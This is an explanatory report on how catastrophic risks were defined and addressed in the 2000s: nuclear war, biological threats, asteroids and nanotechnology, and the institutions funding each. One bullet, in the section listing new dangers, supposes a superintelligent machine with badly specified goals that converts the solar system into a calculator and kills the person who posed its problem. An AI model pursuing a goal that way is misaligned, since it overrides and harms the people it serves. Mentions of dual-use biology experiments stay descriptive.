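# Catastrophic Risk Mitigation in the 2000s and the Neglect of Emerging Technologies

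## What did catastrophic risk mean in the 2000s, and which new technologies raised concern?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. Familiar examples are nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts, and by 2000 each had its own specialists. Scientists' associations campaigned against nuclear arms, public health agencies watched for outbreaks, and astronomers mapped near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits come close to the Earth's. Far fewer people worried about future dangers from emerging technologies, meaning those not yet mature at the time. Their main concerns were molecular nanotechnology (proposed manufacturing that would build objects to atomic precision), advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence. They thought the usual list of global dangers left out some of the worst, and a few of them founded small research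 organisations to work on those it omitted.

### The definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, described the size of a risk by three quantities. Scope is the size of the group at risk. Intensity is how badly the event would affect each member of that group. Probability is the best current estimate of how likely the event is. Setting probability aside, Bostrom drew a grid of six cells:

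| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to live with it. A terminal disaster kills its victims or permanently cripples them. A life sentence in prison is terminal in this sense for the prisoner. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which is slightly broader than humanity, so if enhanced or artificial descendants replaced human beings and flourished, that would not obviously be an existential disaster in his sense.

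"Global catastrophic risk" is the looser term. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) gave it rough thresholds in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of chapters by specialists. A disaster that killed 10 million people or did $10 trillion of damage would qualify, even if some region escaped unharmed, but one that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, would not. They deliberately left the term vague between those points. They also added two categories to the 2002 grid: a "trans-generational" scope for harms that reach all future generations and an "imperceptible" intensity for trivial ones. Existential risks became the most severe subset of global catastrophic risks.

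Ten million deaths is a low threshold by historical standards. The Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward all exceeded it, so researchers can study global catastrophes from the historical record, which they cannot do for human extinction. Other definitions set a much higher threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species* that the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

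### Three cases

Estimates for a nuclear war between India and Pakistan show how much the choice of threshold matters. In a chapter of the 2008 book, the arms-control analyst Joseph Cirincione reproduced estimates of the immediate deaths. Strikes on strategic military targets alone would kill 2 to 4 million people, which falls in the vague zone. Strikes with 50-kiloton weapons on 25 main cities would kill about 12 million, just above that zone, and one-megaton weapons on the same cities would kill about 59 million. Cirincione also cited a 2007 study in which soot from cities set alight by 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs cooled the planet for a decade or more, with a possible death toll equal to that of the Second World War. Estimates have since moved further apart. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one model with more than 2 billion deaths from such a war and another, from a different team, with much less soot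 and milder effects.

Bostrom had ruled this war out as an existential risk in 2002 because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential, though it could destroy the cities attacked. The higher estimates do not clearly overturn that judgement. Two billion deaths would leave about three quarters of humanity alive, and the war would be an existential disaster only if civilisation then collapsed and never recovered.

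The influenza pandemic of 1918 clearly passes the threshold of 10 million deaths. Bostrom and Cirkovic gave a toll of at least 20 to 50 million, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a range of 17.4 million to 100 million. The pandemic falls short of the 10% threshold, since it killed between 1% and 5% of the people then alive. It was also nowhere near existential, because only about 2 to 3% of those who fell ill died, and the world's population and economy kept growing afterwards. Bostrom put influenza epidemics among the disasters that are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

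A permanent world dictatorship might kill comparatively few people and still be an existential disaster. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, but he counted a stable and repressive global regime as existential. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing in the 2008 book, put a 5% probability on a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting a thousand years or more. Taken literally, Bostrom's definition would make even that endurable if freedom eventually returned, which suggests that few people would apply it so strictly. The thresholds of 10 million deaths and 10 trillion dollars do not settle this case either. Bostrom and Cirkovic listed worldwide tyranny as a possible global catastrophe without requiring a minimum number of deaths.

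The dictatorship also raises a difficulty with "potential", because someone has to decide what humanity's potential is. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace Bostrom's conception to two ethical views. One is a form of utilitarianism on which more happy lives are better. The other is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Working from these views, Bostrom counted "technological arrest", in which humanity never becomes highly enhanced and "posthuman", as an existential disaster even if everyone lived on in comfort. Readers who do not share the transhumanist ideal have little reason to agree. But extinction counts as an existential disaster whichever view one takes of humanity's potential, and most of the technological dangers discussed in the 2000s were feared because they might cause it.

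### Why a small probability can matter

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a certain kind of flood has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in any year and would kill 10,000 people. Its expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. Now suppose a global disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 1 billion people. Its expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year, ten times as much. A person who lived for a century would see about ten of the floods but would have a 99.9% chance of never seeing the global disaster, so experience would be a poor guide to which deserved more attention.

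In the foreword to the 2008 book, the cosmologist Martin Rees pointed out that people already reason this way when they buy insurance. In a review of the book, Baum (2009) also concluded that a global catastrophe can be a substantial risk even when its probability is low.

Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that global catastrophic risks are the largest in scope but not necessarily in expected severity. Infectious disease was already killing about 15 million people a year when they wrote. The world population was about 6.7 billion, so an event that killed everyone would need a yearly probability of about 1 in 450 for its expected deaths to match that toll, counting only people already alive.

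Counting future people greatly increases the expected loss from extinction. Beard and Torres cite a calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan that some 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasts another 10 million years. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all of them is an expected loss of 5 billion lives. Much of the case for putting extinction prevention ahead of every other problem depends on counting these people, and Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledged that how much weight to give them is controversial in ethics. The more modest claim that a low probability alone is no reason to ignore a risk does not require counting future people.

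A single expected figure can also hide information that decision-makers would want. In the 2008 book, the systems engineer Yacov Haimes argued for looking at the probabilities of moderate, severe and extreme outcomes separately instead of averaging them. The economist Robin Hanson noted that most road deaths come from many small accidents, whereas most of the expected harm from wars and plagues appears to lie in very rare, very large events, so planning for a typical war or plague would miss most of the loss.

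### Who pays for protection

Reducing these risks is a global public good. Everyone in the world benefits whether or not they paid for it, so each country has reason to underpay. If a programme costs $1 billion and would spare the world an expected loss of $20 billion, the world as a whole should buy it. But a country that would bear 3% of the damage gains only $600 million, which is less than the price, so if it looks only to its own interest it will wait for somebody else to pay. The legal scholar Richard Posner wrote in the 2008 book that smaller and poorer countries hold back in the hope of a free ride on the larger ones, while the larger ones hold back because they do not want to reward free riders. Future generations, who would gain the most from humanity's survival, cannot contribute.

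Bostrom wanted an international framework that would share the cost of reducing risk fairly, but he saw that money would not be enough for every risk. One rich country can pay for an asteroid survey and protect everyone. A ban on a destructive technology is harder, because it can fail if even one country ignores it.

### The new dangers

Four kinds of technology or experiment worried the small group of people thinking about such things around 2000.

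- Molecular nanotechnology might produce self-replicating machines the size of bacteria that would consume the biosphere, or set off an arms race in which each side had a strong incentive to strike first.
- Advanced biotechnology might allow a tyrant, a terrorist or a careless laboratory to make a virus that spread unnoticed for a long time and then killed most of the people it infected.
- Machine intelligence might come to exceed human intelligence while pursuing badly specified goals, like Bostrom's imagined machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device in order to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who posed it.
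- High-energy physics experiments might create a small black hole or a form of "strange" matter that swallowed the Earth, or trigger a collapse of the vacuum itself that would spread at the speed of light.

These worries were very different. Biotechnology already existed, and in 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox strain with 100% mortality. Molecular nanotechnology and superhuman machine intelligence were hypothetical, so they posed practically no danger at the time, and the concern was about later decades. The physics disasters were probably impossible, as most experts believed.

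Bostrom and Cirkovic counted even risks that exist only relative to what people know. In their example, someone who cannot tell whether there is a lion in a cave has good reason to stay out, even if the cave later turns out to be empty.

In Bostrom's account, nanotechnology and biotechnology were harder to control than nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare isotopes and large, conspicuous plants, while a dangerous virus or replicator might need neither. The research behind such a virus or replicator would also often be dual-use, with both beneficial and harmful applications. For example, the same advances in genetics that might yield a doomsday virus would also yield vaccines.

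### Before 2002

Scientists had warned of self-inflicted catastrophe since the first nuclear weapons. Some Manhattan Project physicists briefly feared that a test explosion would ignite the atmosphere, until calculations dispelled the fear. Bostrom called this the first human-made existential risk. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, describe how project scientists in Chicago helped advance the Franck report of June 1945, which foresaw a nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The same circle founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later that year, and in 1947 the magazine put the Doomsday Clock on its cover to show how close humanity was to destroying itself. In 1955 Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and other prominent scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.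 The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started in 1957. The conferences kept scientists on both sides of the Cold War in contact, and Beard and Bronson credit them with vital background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

Scientists then described two ways that a disaster in one place could harm the whole planet. In 1980, when many geologists still doubted that mass extinctions had happened, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sunlight. The identification of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico in 1990 persuaded most of the remaining doubters. According to Beard and Torres, the asteroid idea helped prompt research on nuclear winter, the possibility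 that soot from burning cities would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Sagan and four colleagues published their model of nuclear winter in 1983. The philosopher John Leslie surveyed many such threats in *The End of the World* (1996), a book on the science and ethics of human extinction from which Bostrom borrowed repeatedly. By then concern about emerging technologies was growing too, and an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy in *Wired* brought it to a wide readership in 2000. Bostrom presented an early version of *Existential Risks* in April 2001 at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology, and published it the following year. Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field from that paper, because earlier work had mostly considered one danger at a time and had asked about extinction or collapse, not about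 lost potential. However, Leslie had already surveyed a range of dangers, as had the science writer Isaac Asimov in 1979.

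## Who was already working on nuclear war, biological threats and asteroids?

In 2002 nuclear war, disease and asteroid impacts each had official bodies with legal mandates and regular budgets, while only a few people worried about nanotechnology and machine intelligence. The budgets were very unequal. In the mid-2000s the United States spent more than $5 billion a year on civilian defence against biological attack and $4 million a year on searching for asteroids.

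### Nuclear war

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its main authority comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The agency's regular budget rose from a little over $200 million in 2000 to about $400 million in 2009, and somewhat more than a third of it paid for inspections and related work. Member states had held the budget to zero real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003.

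The agency's results were mixed. Its inspectors verified the dismantling of Libya's weapons programme after 2003, and in 2005 the agency and its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, won the Nobel Peace Prize. But an Iranian exile group, not the agency, revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors that December, then left the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty gave the agency no power over the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Inspections could make it harder for more countries to get the bomb but could do little to prevent a war between countries that already had it.

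The US Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme in 1991, on a proposal by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to help the collapsing Soviet Union secure and destroy its existing arsenal. The Defense Department spent about $400 million a year on it in the 2000s, and related work at the Energy and State departments brought the annual total to about $1 billion. By the end of the decade the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,000 strategic warheads, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons left on their soil.

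Even $1 billion a year was far less than some advisers wanted. In January 2001 an Energy Department task force under Howard Baker and Lloyd Cutler called for about $30 billion over eight to ten years, at least three times that rate, to secure Russia's weapons, materials and expertise. Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier of Harvard estimated in 2004 that full security upgrades covered only about a fifth of Russia's potentially vulnerable nuclear material.

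Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2001 to do what governments could not or would not. Turner pledged $250 million, but a fall in his company's share price later reduced the pledge's value. In August 2002, the Initiative helped remove about 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly two bombs, from a research reactor near Belgrade. The Yugoslav authorities wanted help with the reactor's spent fuel in return. American officials had no authority to pay for that, so the Initiative put up $5 million.

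Pugwash and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had much less money and worked by persuasion. Pugwash kept bringing together scientists and officials from countries hostile to each other, including India and Pakistan. In January 2007 the *Bulletin* moved the Doomsday Clock from seven to five minutes to midnight, and for the first time it cited climate change alongside nuclear weapons.

Yet hardly anyone in the field was studying nuclear winter, which might be the deadliest effect of a nuclear war. Research on it had largely stopped when the Cold War ended. In 2007 Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and a few colleagues returned to it with modern climate models, which could follow the smoke high into the atmosphere and simulate a decade. Toon had been one of Sagan's co-authors in 1983. For the 100-bomb war between India and Pakistan, the group assumed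 about 5 million tonnes of soot, and the average temperature in the model fell by about 1.25°C. For a war that used most of the American and Russian arsenals, they assumed 150 million tonnes, and the temperature fell by 7 to 8°C.

In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory produced one of the much lower soot estimates. The team modelled the fires themselves and found that less of the soot would rise above the level at which rain washes it out. Nobody had the job of settling the question. The IAEA had no mandate for it, and the disarmament groups cited the climate studies but did not run their own models. Robock and Toon relied mainly on ordinary academic grants until 2017, when the foundation Open Philanthropy gave their project about $3 million.

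Official interest came later still. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. The last comparable UN study dated from the 1980s. In June 2025 the US National Academies published a review, ordered by Congress, that found large uncertainties at every step from the weapons used to the effects on people.

Meanwhile the older institutions have weakened. Russia had stopped most of the threat-reduction work on its territory by the end of 2014. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Those two countries hold nearly 90% of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites in June 2025, and inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium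 enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

### Biological threats

Far more people worked on disease than on nuclear war, because doctors and health agencies dealt with ordinary infections every day. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinated the response to international outbreaks. After the respiratory disease SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2003, WHO member states rewrote the International Health Regulations. The new version, in force since 2007, requires countries to report outbreaks that might spread across borders, but the WHO cannot punish those that fail to report.

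The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 addresses deliberate attacks by banning biological weapons outright, but it does not provide for inspectors. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. In 2006 the member states set up a three-person office to support the convention.

US spending on civilian biodefence rose sharply after the autumn of 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Ari Schuler, and later Crystal Franco, tracked the spending for the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*. By their count, the federal government spent roughly $600 million in fiscal year 2001 and about $4 billion the following year, and by 2008 the total since 2001 was close to $50 billion. Much of it paid for research at the National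 Institutes of Health and for hospitals and local health departments, where it also helped against natural epidemics. President George W. Bush separately asked Congress in 2005 for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza.

Congress enacted Project BioShield in 2004 because drug companies had little reason to develop products, such as an anthrax vaccine, that people might never need. The government set aside $5.6 billion over ten years and promised to buy these products. The first large contract, worth $877.5 million, went to a small company called VaxGen for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The government would pay only on delivery. VaxGen missed its deadlines, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. In the same month, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority to support companies through the expensive years of product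 development.

The programme did add to the national stockpile, which by the end of the decade held anthrax vaccine, botulism antitoxin and enough smallpox vaccine for every American. But a stockpile helps only if officials can get the right product to people in time. In January 2010 a bipartisan commission that Congress had created to study weapons of mass destruction gave the government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack. The commission had been too pessimistic about timing when it judged in 2008 that an attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not somewhere in the world by the end of 2013.

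The spending also created a hazard. Universities and agencies built many new high-containment laboratories, and in 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that no agency was responsible for tracking their number. The following year the FBI concluded that the anthrax letters had come from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's own biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, training more people to handle dangerous agents also increased the number who could misuse them.

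### Engineered organisms

Existing biodefence work only partly covered engineered organisms. The agencies had the expertise and the money, but they organised most of their work around lists of known agents such as anthrax and smallpox. Before BioShield could buy a vaccine or drug, the Department of Homeland Security had to find that a particular agent posed a material threat, a procedure better suited to known diseases than to ones nobody had made yet.

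Three experiments brought the problem to public attention. The Australian mousepox result, published early in 2001, alarmed specialists because the altered virus also killed many vaccinated mice. The researchers had consulted officials first, and published partly to warn others. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's laboratory at Stony Brook University in New York announced that it had made infectious poliovirus without starting from a natural sample. Controls on dangerous pathogens had relied on locking up samples, and this result suggested that might not be enough. Some members of Congress proposed a resolution criticising the journal *Science* for publishing it. In February 2003 the editors of leading journals agreed that they would sometimes change or reject a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefit.

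In October 2005, American government and university scientists reported that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus to learn why it had been so deadly and to prepare for another pandemic. In the *New York Times*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, who wrote the *Wired* essay, condemned the publication of the virus's genome. In this case, at least, established biologists and people who worried about future technologies were arguing about the same experiment.

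In late 2003, a US National Academies committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a system of oversight in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report and published as a book in 2004. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they began, including any that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. It wanted universities' existing biosafety committees to review such proposals first, with a national board to advise on hard cases. It preferred review by scientists to government censorship because the same knowledge was needed for medicine and defence.

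The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004, and the board first met in 2005. One of its earliest tasks was to review the 1918 influenza papers shortly before they went to print. It supported publication and asked for a clearer statement of the public health benefit. The board could only advise and had no power to stop an experiment, and it saw the influenza work only after the virus already existed. Its 2007 proposals for identifying "dual-use research of concern" were not binding.

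The US government attached binding conditions to federal funding only after another controversy. In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The board first advised the journals to leave out details, then reversed its position after the papers were revised. In 2012 the government issued its first policy for reviewing such research when it was federally funded, and in 2014 it extended the duty to universities. That year it also paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 with a new review process for the riskiest proposals. Throughout this period, the rules largely didn't cover privately funded work because they were mainly tied to federal funding.

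The government published a broader replacement in May 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly work that could make a pathogen more harmful, and required a stricter policy within 120 days. The National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of projects that summer. The deadline passed in early September without a new policy, which left laboratories unsure what rules they would have to follow.

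The wider institutions that deal with biological threats have also been through upheaval. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the rules for sharing pathogen samples and vaccines to further negotiation. That August, the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that reached the public fastest in the COVID-19 pandemic. American withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, although Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to use AI to help verify compliance.

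### Asteroids

Asteroid searchers had much clearer goals than anyone in nuclear or biological policy. They could estimate how many objects existed, count those they had found and work out how many remained. The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* (2009) traces how Congress set the goals. After an asteroid passed close to the Earth in 1989, an engineers' society urged Congress to act, and in 1990 Congress told NASA to study the problem. In 1998 it directed NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 1 kilometre or more across within ten years.

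Experts had chosen 1 kilometre as a cautious lower limit for the size of an object whose impact would have global consequences. Most estimates put the real boundary at 1.5 to 2 kilometres. An object of that size could cut the world's food production for several years, and many survivors of the impact might starve, though humanity would not die out.

Congress set goals for NASA's asteroid search but provided little money to meet them. NASA was spending about $1 million a year on the search in 1997. A House committee provided $1.6 million for fiscal year 1999, but later bills dropped the item, and NASA had to take money from other programmes to pay the grants it had already awarded. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), the programme then received $4 million a year from 2002 to 2009.

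That money paid for a lot of searching because the searchers could use existing telescopes. The LINEAR project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funded by the air force and NASA, adapted air force technology for tracking satellites and made more than half of all near-Earth asteroid discoveries from 1998 to 2004. The Catalina Sky Survey, with telescopes in Arizona and Australia, then overtook it, partly because a human operator could spot faint moving objects that software missed.

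Searchers reached the 90% goal around 2010, about two years late (Grav, 2023). This was a major success, because objects over 1 kilometre are thought to account for about 90% of the risk from asteroids. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 of these objects as found and an estimated 50 as still to be found.

A NASA team recommended in 2003 that the search for near-Earth objects move on to smaller ones. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, passed by Congress in 2005, set the much harder goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across within 15 years. It also made warning of impacts and protecting against them part of NASA's legal purpose. An asteroid 140 metres across could devastate a region but would not threaten civilisation.

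The National Research Council found in 2009 that the administration had requested no new funds for the law's goal and Congress had appropriated none. NASA had analysed the options in 2007 on the assumption that it would start buying new telescopes that October, but it did not. Two of the five search programmes running in 2005 had closed, mainly because better telescopes had made theirs obsolete, and the operators of the other three said they could not reach the goal. The United States was the only country with an active government survey, but it spent almost nothing on ways to deflect an asteroid.

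The council's final report in 2010 described two ways to finish by 2030. NASA could combine a space telescope with telescopes on the ground if speed mattered most, or use large ground telescopes alone to save money. Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013), written when the foundation was called Open Philanthropy, puts the council's cost estimate at $50 million a year, compared with actual spending of about $20 million.

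The B612 Foundation, a private group founded by former astronauts and scientists in 2002, tried to build the space telescope itself. It planned to raise $450 million over 12 years for an infrared telescope called Sentinel, which would have been the first privately funded mission to deep space. NASA agreed to give technical support but ended the agreement in 2015 after the foundation missed its milestones, and the foundation later abandoned the telescope. Donors had given far less than the project needed, even though the public understood the danger and scientists could measure it.

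NASA's budget for the search grew to $20.5 million in 2013 and $40 million in 2014, but its management did not keep pace. The NASA Office of Inspector General reported in 2014 that a single programme executive was running a "loosely structured conglomerate of research activities" with 64 separate grants, contracts and orders, and no overall plan or milestones. The programme awarded LINEAR $6.5 million over five years even though LINEAR's ability to find asteroids had fallen steeply. The Christian Science Monitor's *Could we stop an asteroid impact?* explained that the programme also had two offices, in Massachusetts and California, with six employees each, and that the observatories had their own staff. News reports sometimes gave the false impression that one person was doing all the work. Only $1 million of the $40 million went to plans for deflecting an asteroid or evacuating people, according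 to Space War.

NASA responded to the audit by creating a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In September 2022, in the first test of asteroid deflection, it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and changed its orbit. More than 70 organisations and individuals from about 30 countries now belong to a UN-endorsed asteroid warning network, and by the end of October 2026 the European probe Hera was close enough to take detailed pictures of Dimorphos, as ESA's NEO Coordination Centre's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) reports.

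The 2020 deadline passed with the survey less than half done. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that 45% of 140-metre objects had been found by April 2025, up from 24% in September 2014. The audit published in 2014 had given only about 10% for that time. Progress was slow on either figure, and part of the difference may come from the estimated total, because undiscovered asteroids can't be counted directly and a new estimate can change the percentage even if no more are found.

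Completeness falls quickly with size. The charter for a congressional hearing, the House Subcommittee on Space & Aeronautics' *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), gave these figures from a federal strategy of 2023:

| Diameter | Estimated number | Share found | Effect of an impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 1 km | Up to 1,000 | About 95% | Global |
| Over 140 m | Up to 25,000 | About 42% | Regional |
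| Over 50 m | More than 230,000 | Under 8% | Destruction in a city |

The asteroid 2024 YR4 showed why the smallest of these matter. Astronomers found it in December 2024 and estimated it to be 53 to 67 metres across, well below the size in the 2005 law. In January 2025 its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 rose above 1%, the level at which NASA has to notify the rest of the government. The chance reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had recorded for an asteroid of that size, before further observations cut it to almost nothing. The warning system worked as intended, but no spacecraft was ready to send. The News International's *‘Earth is defenseless against city-killer asteroids’* reported that Nancy Chabot, a planetary scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said in February 2026 that nobody could have deflected such an object and that she did not see the investment being made.

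The coordination office was also thinly managed. In May 2025 it still had only one full-time civil servant overseeing it, with one contractor to help. Since 2016 it had averaged the equivalent of about 4.5 full-time employees, most of whom also had other duties. Two internal reviews in 2023 had identified the problem, but officials told NASA's Office of Inspector General that neither had changed the office's staff, funding or authority. The auditors traced part of the difficulty to the office's place in NASA's science directorate, where it competes for money with exploration missions. Many planetary scientists would rather fund new discoveries about the solar system than the completion of a hazard catalogue. The auditors made six recommendations, including stable funding for the next space telescope and a long-term plan for the whole programme, and NASA accepted them fully or in part.

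That telescope, NEO Surveyor, will detect the heat of dark asteroids that reflect little light, and it can search closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. NASA expected to need $174.2 million for it in 2023 but received $90 million. The shortfall delayed the project, which helped raise its estimated cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion and move its committed launch date from 2026 to June 2028. The manufacturer has since delivered the telescope's sunshade ahead of schedule, in May 2026, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*, and Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives a planned launch date of September 2027. If the survey takes the expected 10 to 12 years, the telescope will meet the 2020 goal between about 2037 and 2040.

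The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile may bring much of that progress sooner. It began a ten-year survey of the southern sky on 29 June 2026, and The Planetary Society's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory* says astronomers expect it to raise the share of 140-metre objects found to 70%. The Washington Times (2026) reported that NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the share at about 40% in February 2026. This is probably a rounding of the earlier counts, not a decline. Astronomers knew of 42,832 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes by November 2026, compared with fewer than 500 near-Earth objects in 1998.

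Funding is again uncertain. The White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by nearly half for both 2026 and 2027 (Koeppel, 2026, *NASA is betting on cheaper missions as a way to sustain science*). Congress largely rejected the 2026 cut. The 2026 request would also have cancelled a mission to Apophis, an asteroid about 340 metres across that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029.

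### Many organisations and enough money

The number of organisations working on a danger is a poor measure of whether it is getting enough attention. The 2023 American strategy for planetary defence assigned roles to 17 federal departments, agencies and offices, from the State Department to the Geological Survey. But the office at the centre of this work had one full-time civil servant, and most of the 17 had higher priorities.

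Whether the money was enough depended on the task. Four million dollars a year, with help from the air force, was nearly enough to find the asteroids that could cause a global catastrophe, but far too little to find those that could destroy a region. Biodefence had about a thousand times as much, but a large budget for anthrax vaccine did not fund inspections for biological weapons or reviews of which experiments should go ahead.

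There was still useful work for newcomers to fund on the established dangers. A donor with $30 million a year could have closed the funding gap that the National Research Council identified in the asteroid search, and a few million dollars would have multiplied the research on nuclear winter. These openings were hard to see from outside because both fields already had famous institutions. A philanthropist who judged by the number of organisations would have passed over both.

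## What had been done about nanotechnology and machine intelligence?

Nanotechnology received far more money in the 2000s than the asteroid search. The US government spent $464 million on it in fiscal year 2001 and $1.7 billion in 2009, according to the congressional briefing *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Sargent, 2011). Almost all of this paid for new materials, devices and basic science, and the small part reserved for safety went mainly to studying whether tiny particles harm people and the environment. Most of the attention to the dangers that worried Bostrom, self-replicating machines and a nanotechnology arms race, came from two small non-profit groups. Machine intelligence had one such group, which had originally aimed to build a superhuman machine as fast as possible.

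### How replicating machines could escape

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology for a general audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Its basic tool would be the assembler, a microscopic machine that holds reactive molecules in precise positions so that they bond where the designer wants. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. In Drexler's example, each one takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy, so the population doubles 36 times in ten hours and one machine becomes 68 billion. Within two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of materials long before.

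This kind of growth normally stops when materials run out. The feared replicator would avoid that limit by breaking down plants and other organic matter for energy and parts. Bacteria already do this, but competitors, predators and viruses keep them in check, and a machine made of tougher materials might resist all three. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by the nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reprints Drexler's warning that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Enthusiasts called this the "grey goo" problem.

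The machines probably could not consume the biosphere in a matter of days. Freitas calculated in 2000 that their speed would be limited by the heat released when they took living matter apart. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months. Faster machines would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner. Even 20 months is a short time to invent a defence.

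Bostrom worried less about an accidental release than a deliberate one, because engineers could prevent accidents in several ways. They could avoid self-replication, keep the machines in sealed containers, make them depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, or design them so that almost any copying error would disable them. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group founded in 2002, added that grey goo would need five abilities in one tiny machine. The machine would have to move around, protect itself from its surroundings, carry its own blueprints and computer, digest whatever it came across, and build copies of itself from the results. A machine in a factory does not need to move around or digest what it finds, so engineers building a useful product would have little reason to combine all five.

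Someone who wanted to kill everyone would leave out the safeguards. A destructive replicator also looked much easier to make than a defence against one. Drexler had proposed an "active shield", an artificial immune system of tiny machines that would find and destroy rogue replicators. The shield would have to be in place around the world before the first attack, so Bostrom expected a dangerous period after the weapon was built but before the shield was ready.

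### Why an arms race might be worse

The physicist Mark Gubrud argued in 1997 that nanotechnology would make the balance between rival states much less stable than nuclear weapons had. Factories that can copy themselves can expand very quickly, so a country that starts slightly earlier can end up with far more weapons. If two countries could each double their arsenals every day, the one that started ten days earlier would have about a thousand times as many weapons, and neither could safely pause. Bostrom took up the argument and called this arms race instability.

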